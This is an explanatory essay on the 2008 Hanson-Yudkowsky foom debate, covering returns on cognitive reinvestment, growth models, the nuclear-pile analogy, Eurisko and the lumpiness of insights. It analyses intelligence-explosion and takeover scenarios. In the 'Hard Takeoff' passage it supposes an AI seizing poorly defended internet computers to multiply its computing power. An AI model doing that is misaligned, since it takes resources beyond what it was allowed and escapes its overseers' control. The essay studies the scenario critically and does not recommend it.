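# Returns on cognitive reinvestment in the 2008 foom debate and its sequels

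## What did the 2008 debate ask?

The foom debate was an exchange of blog posts, mostly from November and December 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about what would happen once machines could make machines smarter. Yudkowsky thought that a single artificial intelligence might improve itself so quickly that within weeks, or even hours, nothing else on Earth could compete with it. Hanson thought that machine intelligence would speed up the whole economy enormously, but that no single project was likely to capture most of the gains. Much of their disagreement was about a question economists ask of any investment, which is how much an investor gets back by reinvesting the proceeds.

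### Good's argument

The idea is older than the debate. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959. Good's best-known version is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

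The philosopher David Chalmers later reconstructed the argument step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine that is smarter than any person. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one smarter than the smartest machine people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one smarter than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor.

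The word "smarter" doesn't specify an amount. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent better than its designer, the next is 5 percent better than the first, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine is better than the one that built it, as Good said, but none is even 22 percent better than the machine that started the series. Good needed the gains to stay large to get an explosion, and he gave no reason why they should.

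Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and Thorstad denies that the intelligence of computers grew by anything close to that. This is a reason not to expect much from hardware alone, but it doesn't settle what better algorithms might do, which Yudkowsky cared more about.

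### The two bloggers and their guests

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson's main model of machine intelligence was the emulation, or em, which is a scanned human brain run as software. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI programmed by people that then rewrites its own code. Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts about ems, and the economist James Miller wrote one, "Billion Dollar Bots".

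Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly took turns posting, and they also argued in the comments. The ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a selection of comments, and a few earlier and later pieces. Both men knew Robert Aumann's theorem that two ideally rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, so they spent a surprising amount of time looking for the source of their disagreement. The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), reviewing the 730-page book in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, thought the source was partly temperament. He observed that Hanson likes to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky likes to reason from mechanisms to things nobody has seen yet.

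Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process as fast as it can, and emerge able to undercut most industries in the world. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson then turned to the idea of a small team of AIs, or a single one, improving itself until it takes over, and asked, "what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

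One reply is that Engelbart's feedback loop sped up too little of the work. In Häggström's rough numbers, if writing takes 2 percent of research time, even a perfect word processor saves only 2 percent, and the next improvement saves less. An AI's own thinking might account for 90 percent of the work of improving it, but Häggström was not sure that this difference is enough to defend Yudkowsky's argument. If the thinking became instantaneous, the other 10 percent of the work would remain. The whole process would run ten times faster but would then be limited by deliveries and equipment, unless the AI found ways to improve those too.

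### What foom means

In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. He used "fast" to mean "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "foom" to mean "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

Hanson held the moderate position in the debate, but he accepted more of this than one might expect. He reads economic history as a few long periods of steady doubling, which he calls growth modes. Near the end of the exchange, he wrote that historical trends suggest watching for a change, sometime in the next century, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster, and that the transition might take several years. Yudkowsky put the world economy's doubling time at sixteen years, which a hundredfold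 speedup would cut to about two months and a thousandfold speedup to about six days. When the ebook came out, a post at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on a gradual and decentralized arrival, but its author was surprised that Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would matter a great deal and could make growth much faster. Their first disagreement was about the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Hanson found Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive. He said that dozens of things speed one another up in a real economy, and that the combined result is usually plain exponential growth, but that anyone can get a model to predict infinite growth by picking out two of them and ignoring diminishing returns. Yudkowsky claimed that the search for better designs of minds had not run into diminishing returns on the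 way up to human intelligence, and that the human mind has so many visible flaws that there must be room for improvement beyond it. He did not claim that the search would never run into them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would get the gains, which Hanson called "the real sticking point". He could picture the AI sector as a whole growing very quickly, but had trouble picturing one project far ahead of all the others.

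### Returns and reinvestment

Yudkowsky explained reinvestment with a bond that costs $100 and pays $10 a year. Over thirty years, an owner who spends the interest receives $300, while one who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate gains about $1,645. The first owner's total is *y* = *m*·*t*, where *t* is time and *m* the yearly payment. The second owner's total grows at a rate that depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y* (with *m* now the interest rate), so it follows an exponential curve. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why feedback changes the shape of a curve, but warned that nobody can describe a self-improving AI by solving equations this simple.

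Cognitive reinvestment works like reinvesting money, but with intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report that followed the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) describes it as putting computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into thinking that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. The returns are the further improvement that a given amount of this thinking yields.

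In a made-up example, an AI starts with an ability of 100, meaning it can do 100 units of thinking per round, and it uses them all to improve itself. In the first round, 100 units of thinking add 10 units of ability. With constant returns, every 100 units still add 10 in later rounds. With increasing returns, the gain per 100 units doubles each round, to 20, then 40. With diminishing returns, it halves, to 5, then 2.5.

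| Ability after round | Increasing returns | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 132 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 185 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 333 | 146 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 865 | 161 | 120.6 |

The middle column is the easiest to misread. Constant returns are enough for exponential growth, because the AI has more thinking to invest each round. If outside researchers instead supplied a fixed 100 units of effort per round, the same constant returns would give linear growth: 110, 120, 130.

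Pointing out that returns diminish doesn't settle much either. Someone who wants to rule out foom has to say how fast they fall. In the table, the yield halves every round, and the AI never gets past about 121. If the yield instead falls to a half of its first value in the second round, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, there is no ceiling, though the AI needs about a thousand rounds to reach 210.

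### Size, time and ownership

The word "foom" combines claims about how large a gain is, how long a round of improvement takes, and who keeps the result. Hanson and Yudkowsky often argued about all three at once, though one can be true without the others.

In the constant-returns column, an AI doubles its ability in a little over seven years if each round takes a year, and in a little over seven hours if each round takes an hour, even though the returns are identical. An AI with hourly rounds and sharply diminishing returns would make nearly all the improvements it ever could in an afternoon and end the day about a fifth better than it began. That is fast, but the gain is too small to call an explosion.

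Chalmers drew a related distinction between an intelligence explosion and what he called a speed explosion, in which the machines need not get any smarter. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work, and that computers now do the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the computers run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would fit within four years, though physical limits would stop it first. Yudkowsky had published a version of this argument in 1996, but by 2008 he found it "horrifyingly naive".

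Ownership is also a separate question, because the same returns to research could put one company far ahead or keep them all close together. Suppose one company's AI doubles in ability every month while its rivals' AIs double every year. After a year the company is ahead by a factor of about two thousand. If every discovery instead leaks to the rivals within days, their AIs also double every month, and no company gets far ahead.

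An exchange on 10 and 11 December shows how easily these get mixed together, as it moved from the amount of growth to its speed and then to whether one project could keep its lead. Hanson estimated that for an AI to go from unimportant to world-conquering within a week, its ability, measured as something like economic output, would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with machines the size of molecules), and more growth after that. The next day he added that his core argument did not require the foom to happen in a week, and that two years would be fast enough. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year,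 the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years, though with difficulty.

### The main documents

- November and December 2008: the posts on Overcoming Bias. Two forerunners, one by each man, date from 23 June of that year.
- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York.
- 2013: MIRI publishes the ebook, with a transcript of the Jane Street debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala. It also contains Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which restates the dispute as a problem about growth curves.
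- 2014: Hanson returns to the subject in a further post, which Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, list among the material that came too late for the ebook.
- 2017: the two argue over AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned to play Go without studying human games.
- 2021: Yudkowsky discusses the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual acceleration.
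- 6 May 2022: Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, looks at the question again.
- 2026: economists publish papers on how growth would behave once AI does the research.

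## Why would reinvested intelligence speed up its own growth?

On 23 June 2008, five months before the main exchange, Yudkowsky posted "Optimization and the Singularity", which the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky reprints as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He treated natural selection and human thought as two kinds of optimization, a process that finds rare good designs among a huge number of useless ones. Randomly shuffling a car's parts will almost never produce anything that travels, whereas engineers reliably produce a car. Yudkowsky then asked how often an optimizer's products improve the optimizer itself.

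A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but cats have not changed that process. Only a few products of evolution, such as cells, DNA and sex, have changed how evolution works. Yudkowsky thought a smart programmer would come up with ideas like these in the first ten minutes, yet biologists use them to divide up the whole history of life.

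Human thought designs things much faster than evolution does. An engineer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and writing preserves the design for others to build on, whereas what a cat learns is lost when it dies. But although people have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, they have not redesigned their brains, and the engineer's brain has the same parts as the brains of the first farmers.

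### The layers of optimization

In later posts Yudkowsky divided the work behind any achievement into five levels. His example of an achievement was a bridge.

| Level | For people | For a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Building a particular bridge | Any particular task, including redesigning itself |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Its stored facts |
| Metaknowledge | Science and mathematics, as ways of finding things out | Its methods of finding things out |
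| Cognitive | The brain circuitry that does the thinking | Its own algorithms |
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the circuitry | Its programmers at first, later the AI itself |

A change at a lower level affects all the levels above it. Writing and science changed how people look for knowledge, and computers sped up much of the work, but Yudkowsky held that none of them changed the brain's circuitry. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start thinking in accordance with it. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment accomplishes nothing. Researchers who typed a lot of knowledge into AI programs, without the hidden algorithms that let people use knowledge, produced very little intelligence.

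These examples are good evidence that the circuitry matters, but not that it is easy to improve. In the most relevant one, Yudkowsky argued that the best training in clear thinking at the time could not turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, but a few minor genetic quirks in brain design evidently could. If he was right, small genetic changes can make a brain much better than average. But sexual reproduction found Einstein's brain by reshuffling genes over a very large number of births, so we can't infer from this example how quickly a designer could find the next such brain.

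Yudkowsky compared history so far to someone leaping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near even better ones. The jumper keeps reaching better islands with the same legs, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code would be changing its legs. He called this folding the graph in on itself, meaning that you take the curve relating effort to results and let the results supply the effort.

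This is why Yudkowsky thought Hanson was wrong to plot economic output against time. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe the economy would double every seven years, because the drugs would barely change the brain's circuitry. For an AI that redesigns itself, he thought even a doubling time of one month was far too slow.

### Hanson's test against history

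Hanson answered the same day, in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by level. New optimizers, such as natural selection or human culture, would matter most, followed by changes to how an optimizer works, such as sex or science, and then by everything else. If so, growth should have sped up most with the biggest changes of level, and Hanson checked whether it had.

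The list Hanson used has five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five changed how evolution works, and none introduced a new optimizer. In the human record, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although only the arrival of humans brought a new optimizer. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farming much. Hanson thought farming came from a slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

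Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into the post and said he had not even thought of farming as a major innovation. In November he added that population and output are poor measures of the speed of optimization. A new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better can displace the old kind and leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but he offered no such measurements.

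This keeps Hanson's data from counting against the theory, but it also removes most of the theory's historical support. Hanson had raised this problem in June. If past meta-level changes don't line up with speedups in growth, he asked, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?"

Yudkowsky answered that changes of level have been too rare to shape the overall pattern of history. Evolution cannot favor a change because it will help a thousand generations later, so a change like sex has to bring some advantage almost at once or it dies out. Most of history therefore consists of ordinary innovations making other innovations possible, and he argued that people should look at how much happened without recursion and imagine adding it. Hanson agreed that changes of level may well be bigger on average than other innovations. But he said that an innovation's impact depends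 on much more than its level, and by then neither of them was defending the simple ranking by level.

### Cascades

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008) began a list of reasons to expect sudden jumps in the growth of a self-improving mind, which he finished the next day with recursion and magic. He had already divided an optimizer's speed into three factors: how many good improvements it can reach, the resources it has for searching (computing power for a program, population for a species), and how well it uses those resources.

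In a cascade, one development makes further, different developments reachable, which increases the supply of possible improvements. In Yudkowsky's example, farming kept people in one place, which led to repeated trade, then records of debts, then writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. He suspected that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a subject to one such specialist was a bigger gain than going from a single hunter-gatherer to those hundred farmers. He thought something similar had happened on the way from apes to humans.

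Cascades can make progress accelerate even if the optimizer never gets any better. The more genes or knowledge there are, the more places there are to make a useful change. Yudkowsky said that this alone can produce exponential growth. Cascades are also the only source of increasing returns on his list for which he had plenty of historical examples. But he admitted that it seems very difficult to predict what will cascade, and the idea doesn't guarantee that there will always be another step.

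### Cycles and the Chicago pile

A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that split another. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers.

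On 2 December 1942, with the fifty-seventh layer in place, the team slowly withdrew the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons. Each time they pulled it out further, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before the first step, Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where it would stop. At 3:25 p.m. he asked for another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. The value of *k* was now 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000.

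If *k* had been 0.9994, each split atom would have started a chain of about 1,700 fissions on average before the chain died out. At 1.0006, the chain has no such limit. Yudkowsky liked the story because a difference of about a tenth of one percent in *k* changed the outcome so much. Someone who assumed that fifty-seven layers would behave much like fifty-six would have estimated *k* well but badly underestimated the radiation.

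How fast the reaction grows depends on the length of a neutron generation as well as on *k*. At a *k* of 1.0006, output doubles in about 1,155 generations. In Fermi's pile this took two minutes, because some neutrons are released only after a delay, when the by-products of the split atoms decay. In a later post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky described an accident with a sphere of plutonium that needs only its prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, to sustain the reaction. With the same *k*, he wrote, its output can double in a tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times as fast as in the pile, with the same returns.

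The pile shows self-sustaining growth, but not increasing returns. A constant *k* gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, just as constant returns do. For growth to speed up, either *k* has to rise or the generations have to get shorter. Yudkowsky himself wrote that human knowledge already builds on itself with a *k* above 1, and the result has been the growth people are used to. So a *k* above 1 is not enough to make an AI's growth unusual.

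In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described a way for *k* to rise. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a large number, and has ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, any improvement to its code now applies to ten thousand times as much hardware, so it is more likely to lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to piling up more uranium, which gives every neutron more atoms to hit. The argument is sound for a single jump, but to keep raising *k* this way, the AI would have to keep finding more hardware on the same scale.

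He also said the analogy breaks down because uranium atoms are much alike, while nobody can make the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. AI's *k* would therefore be an average over very different discoveries, and it would change as the AI used up some possibilities and opened up others.

A reader named Tyrrell objected that the Fermi story didn't establish anything Hanson would have disputed. He added that if anyone in the debate resembled Fermi, it was Hanson, who was making a definite prediction from a worked-out model. Another reader replied that Fermi had known the mechanism and could check his numbers in advance, whereas Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. That reply is fair, but Yudkowsky had no numbers for AI's *k* either.

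Hanson had described cycles of his own twelve days earlier, when he introduced UberTool, whose tools improve one another. He thought such loops contribute to growth all the time, and that occasionally a set of tools improves together especially quickly. But he thought these bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

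### Insight

An insight is a piece of understanding that makes many other problems easier. Newton's calculus was Yudkowsky's standard example. To illustrate problem-solving without insight, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five because it solves some problem in their environment. Later they evolve the ability to add six to odd numbers. They accumulate special cases until these cover nearly everything they meet. By then general addition would bring them no advantage, so they never evolve it.

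Evolution mostly works in this piecemeal way, though it has occasionally produced something more general. The ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it first evolved.

Yudkowsky had some evidence that insight, which improves how well an optimizer uses its resources, can also change the shape of the returns. In a comment, Michael Vassar observed that people seem to rise through the chess rankings roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a search program usually needs exponentially more time to make the same gains. Yudkowsky found this natural, since Deep Blue, a chess computer, searched through raw positions, while Garry Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game. If this holds more widely, steeply diminishing returns may be a feature of crude search, and an AI that understood its own design would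 suffer from them less. This is a better argument for expecting good returns than the nuclear pile analogy, though it rests on a casual observation about one game.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that an insight doesn't make a cycle. Nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, then one three times as powerful. An insight raises productivity once, and the next one has to come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky expected a particularly large jump when an AI became able to work on the theory of AI, meaning that it could rewrite the standard textbook on the subject as well as its own code.

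Hanson expected that, as usual, the easy wins would go first and the remaining problems would be very hard. Yudkowsky called this kind of story a fairy tale. He asked why returns to intelligent design should start diminishing just where a gentle takeoff would require it, and why the easy wins should run out near the human level rather than far above it. The second question is a good one, and Hanson's experience of AI research doesn't answer it. But Hanson's story is plausible, because people who try the most promising ideas first are left with less promising ones. A cascade can replace those ideas with new ones, but whether it does so quickly enough depends on quantities that neither man had estimated.

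### Recursion

Recursion means improving the process that does the improving. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine giving a sophisticated AI the job of writing a chess program. It would use its knowledge and algorithms much as a human programmer would. But if its job is to find a better way to store and retrieve memories than a certain algorithm X, and its own memory happens to run on X, it can install the new algorithm in itself and start the next task with a better memory. The object level and the metacognitive level in the table of levels have then become the same.

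Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Many innovations have widened the range of things people can usefully change, and each one makes it easier to improve everything else, but growth rates have rarely changed. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how much of an improvement people can reinvest in making further improvements, and he didn't think office work with better software allowed much of this. He also insisted that people need to recognize that inventing agriculture is different from rewriting one's own source code before they can argue about whether the two would behave alike. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether they would.

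Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that roughly constant natural selection produced better brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that roughly constant brains then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. He reasoned that if minds that stay the same can produce exponential growth, minds that improve as they go should produce even faster growth, unless the improvements quickly stop leading to more.

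Just after writing this, he added a note partly retracting it. He was confident that material resources had grown exponentially because people reinvest them. He was no longer sure it made sense to say the same of knowledge, since that would mean humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history.

Even if knowledge grows exponentially, whether a fully recursive mind has a runaway depends on how much smarter the new knowledge makes it. If every doubling of its knowledge lets the mind think 10 percent faster, the doublings come at shorter and shorter intervals and growth runs away, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the gain in speed instead halves with each doubling, the mind soon stops getting noticeably faster, and its knowledge keeps doubling at a nearly steady pace.

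Yudkowsky had to show that new knowledge would keep making an AI much smarter. When people asked him whether each further step might require exponentially more work, he pointed to the evolution of human intelligence, which showed no sign of such an increase. He said less about whether an AI redesigning itself would get the same returns as natural selection.

### Two programs that improved themselves and stalled

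Programs that could improve themselves already existed, and Yudkowsky had to explain why they hadn't led to runaway growth. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. A compiler is also a program, so someone can run it on its own code. The result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimizations as before, so running it on itself again brings no further improvement.

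Yudkowsky noticed an exception. A compiler with a very long list of possible tricks might run out of time before trying them all, and a faster version would get further down the list. He supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and that the gain from each pass is proportional to the work the compiler gets done. A second pass then makes it 24 percent faster than the original, a third makes it 24.8 percent faster, and further passes never take it beyond 25 percent. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2, and the compiler stalls because being faster does little to help it find further speedups.

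Eurisko was a harder case for him. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built it around 1980 to discover things using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It worked on designing computer chips and fleets for Traveller, a space war game, and became the game's champion without having played a human before. It also had heuristics for inventing new heuristics, which it could apply to themselves. For example, it started with a heuristic to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. According to Lenat, most of the intellectual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics that could modify themselves without usually breaking.

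Yudkowsky called Lenat's program Eurisko more recursive than either human beings or natural selection. It stopped making progress even though Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics. Yudkowsky thought this was because it lacked insight. It changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, and that kind of search finds few improvements. He was not surprised that a program so much less intelligent than a person could not keep improving itself.

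That may well be right, but Yudkowsky had no independent evidence for it. Saying that Eurisko's *k* was below 1 only restates that it stalled, and nobody had measured its insight. Hanson complained that Lenat had his own theory of what had gone wrong, which had led him to start Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge entered by hand. Hanson found that theory quite plausible and thought Yudkowsky should at least explain why it was mistaken. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts.

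Eurisko also fits Hanson's claim in June that an AI with the full ability to change how it thinks need not have anything like the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky would not have denied this, but he thought a sufficiently intelligent program would have that wisdom and use it to gain more. Eurisko shows that recursion is not enough without that wisdom. It doesn't show how much intelligence would be enough, or whether the same program would have kept improving with more knowledge of the world.

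### Magic

The last item on the list is magic, Yudkowsky's term for advances that people cannot foresee. Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines. A few visionaries might have suggested space travel, but not nanotechnology. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Victorians and the people who surprised them were all human. He expected greater surprises from a newcomer more intelligent than humans, just as a wolf could not foresee a gun.

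An AI that is smarter than people and is trying to become smarter still may find bigger shortcuts than people can think of. This possibility, called "magic" in the debate, is a reason not to treat the improvements we can imagine today as the limit of what such an AI could do. It is not a reason to think that AI will become smarter than people, because the argument applies only once something already is. Until then, magic makes the returns more uncertain but not larger.

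### Untested abstractions

Hanson made a more general complaint on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far". He wrote that it is far too easy to come up with new theories and concepts. People should test them on subjects where there is plenty of evidence, and for remote and unfamiliar subjects they should rely on ideas that have already worked. If a physicist invents a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe, Hanson would first want to know where to find some nearby, or how to make it. He preferred the abstractions of economists who study growth and research, because hundreds of people had spent decades checking those abstractions against each other and against data.

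In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky wrote that economists, as far as he could tell, don't ask where discoveries come from, and he invited correction. Hanson and a reader named Jon pointed him to work on endogenous growth, which treats new ideas as a product of the economy rather than something that comes from outside it. He withdrew the remark and went to read the literature.

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by one of the central models, in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, ten ideas allow 120 combinations and a hundred allow 161,700, so there are soon far more possible ideas than anyone can explore. He argued that the model went on to use only the scarcity of explorers, so any other account with more ideas than people to explore them would fit the same data equally well. The data therefore couldn't support the claim about how people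 get ideas, and he thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on that claim would soon find it useless.

The criticism is a good one, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's levels of optimization. They too fit the past, and he had just explained over several posts that neither the fossil record nor economic growth gave them a clear test. In "Hard Takeoff" he said that an AI's progress would involve too many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls for any mathematics to predict its course. That was sensible to admit, but it meant that he had no figures for anyone to check, whereas Hanson's simple models could be shown to be wrong.

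Yudkowsky's best reply to the demand for tested ideas was to ask which abstractions someone could have tested before human intelligence appeared and then used to predict what it would do. Hanson said that it was hard to know what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers might well have had too little to do a decent job. So a forecaster who relies only on tested ideas may miss something as important as the arrival of human beings, but knowing this doesn't help the forecaster decide which untested ideas to believe.

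## Does progress come from a few large insights or many small ones?

Hanson's closest real example of UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another, was Douglas Engelbart's team. The team worked on better computer tools for years but never became exceptionally productive, even at improving those tools.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed any big idea. He thought that even if Engelbart had traveled through time to see modern software, it would have made little difference. A tool needs a few key insights, but to work well it also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team can have the key insights years before anyone else and still lack the small ones.

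Yudkowsky answered in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He thought Engelbart had imagined users as clever and careful as himself, and that no software could make other people like that. His example was the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, which forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in. After more than a year, they had produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He also argued that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work, because they didn't change the hidden brain processes that produce good ideas.

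Most of the progress Engelbart's team relied on came from outside, too. Yudkowsky calculated that if a firm creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a percent. Even if the 50 percent gain led to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent, the firm's productivity would be multiplied by only about 1.67, which would not help much against a world with a thousand times as many brains. Yudkowsky concluded that to go foom, a project must itself do as much as possible of the work that drives its progress.

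Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that human toolmakers depend on a vast number of other people. He thought an AI could be different because it might take over more and more of that intellectual work. It could then supply the thousands of small insights itself, but first somebody would have to make it good enough at thinking to do so. How likely one project is to build such an AI alone depends partly on how many insights that requires.

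### About ten, or one or two

At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Yudkowsky estimated that people needed "about ten" more major insights before they could build a mind (Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook, p. 445). He was sure that the number was not one or a thousand, and doubted that it was a hundred. He used the theory of causality in a textbook by the computer scientist Judea Pearl as his measure of one major insight. He had compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it left unexplained, but admitted that the estimate was one of his more intuitive claims.

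Five pages later, Yudkowsky says "you just need one or two". He was answering a different question, so this doesn't contradict his earlier statement. Hanson had said that a machine in a basement could outdo the whole world only if there were many powerful insights to exploit. Yudkowsky meant that one or two might give the machine a large enough advantage, as he believed they had for humans.

He also argued that the design of the brain can't be very complicated, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and at least 90 percent of that is probably junk. This is a reasonable argument against needing an enormous design, but the remaining 75 megabytes could hold the text of dozens of long books, which is plenty of room for a thousand insights.

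In a comment on page 144, Hanson wrote that insights vary enormously in how many problems they help with, and that their sizes probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. On page 496, he listed his reasons to think that powerful insights into the architecture of minds, meaning their design rather than the knowledge and skills stored in them, are "quite rare". He compared a mind to a city. He predicted that few people would move to a new city in the desert even if it had better roads and subways than New York, because a city's value comes mainly from the many people in it doing many specific things.

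Hanson relied most on research on innovation, which he read as showing that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers usually recognized a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. Lenat had also concluded that Eurisko's main limitation was how little it knew.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that intelligence has a few major causes. Hanson replied that the pattern could come from clever people having children together, or from some general feature of brain chemistry. Yudkowsky also thought that people's consistent reasoning mistakes left a lot of room for a better design. Hanson answered that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, so cheaper computing would reduce the errors without any new architecture. Hanson's replies offer other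 explanations for Yudkowsky's evidence but don't rule out large insights.

A woman in the audience asked whether a long series of small improvements, each making the next one easier, would soon look just like one or two big ones. Hanson answered that the number of contributors matters, since a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. That is a reason to expect a community to beat a lone project, but it doesn't answer her point about a project that makes the whole series of improvements by itself.

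### How much a power law leaves open

Economists and computer scientists use "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which total progress depends on a few large advances. Hanson listed "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, among the things that make some competitors much better than others. A power law is consistent with nearly any degree of lumpiness, so describing AI research with one does not establish how lumpy it is.

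In the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, the chance that an insight is larger than some size *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest size and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly large insights become rare. The top fraction *p* of insights are those larger than *m*·*p*^(−1/α). If α is greater than 1, dividing their combined size by that of all insights gives their share of progress, *p*^(1−1/α).

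| Tail exponent α | Share from the largest 0.1% | Share from the largest 1% | Share from the largest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 39% | 53% | 80% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 34% |

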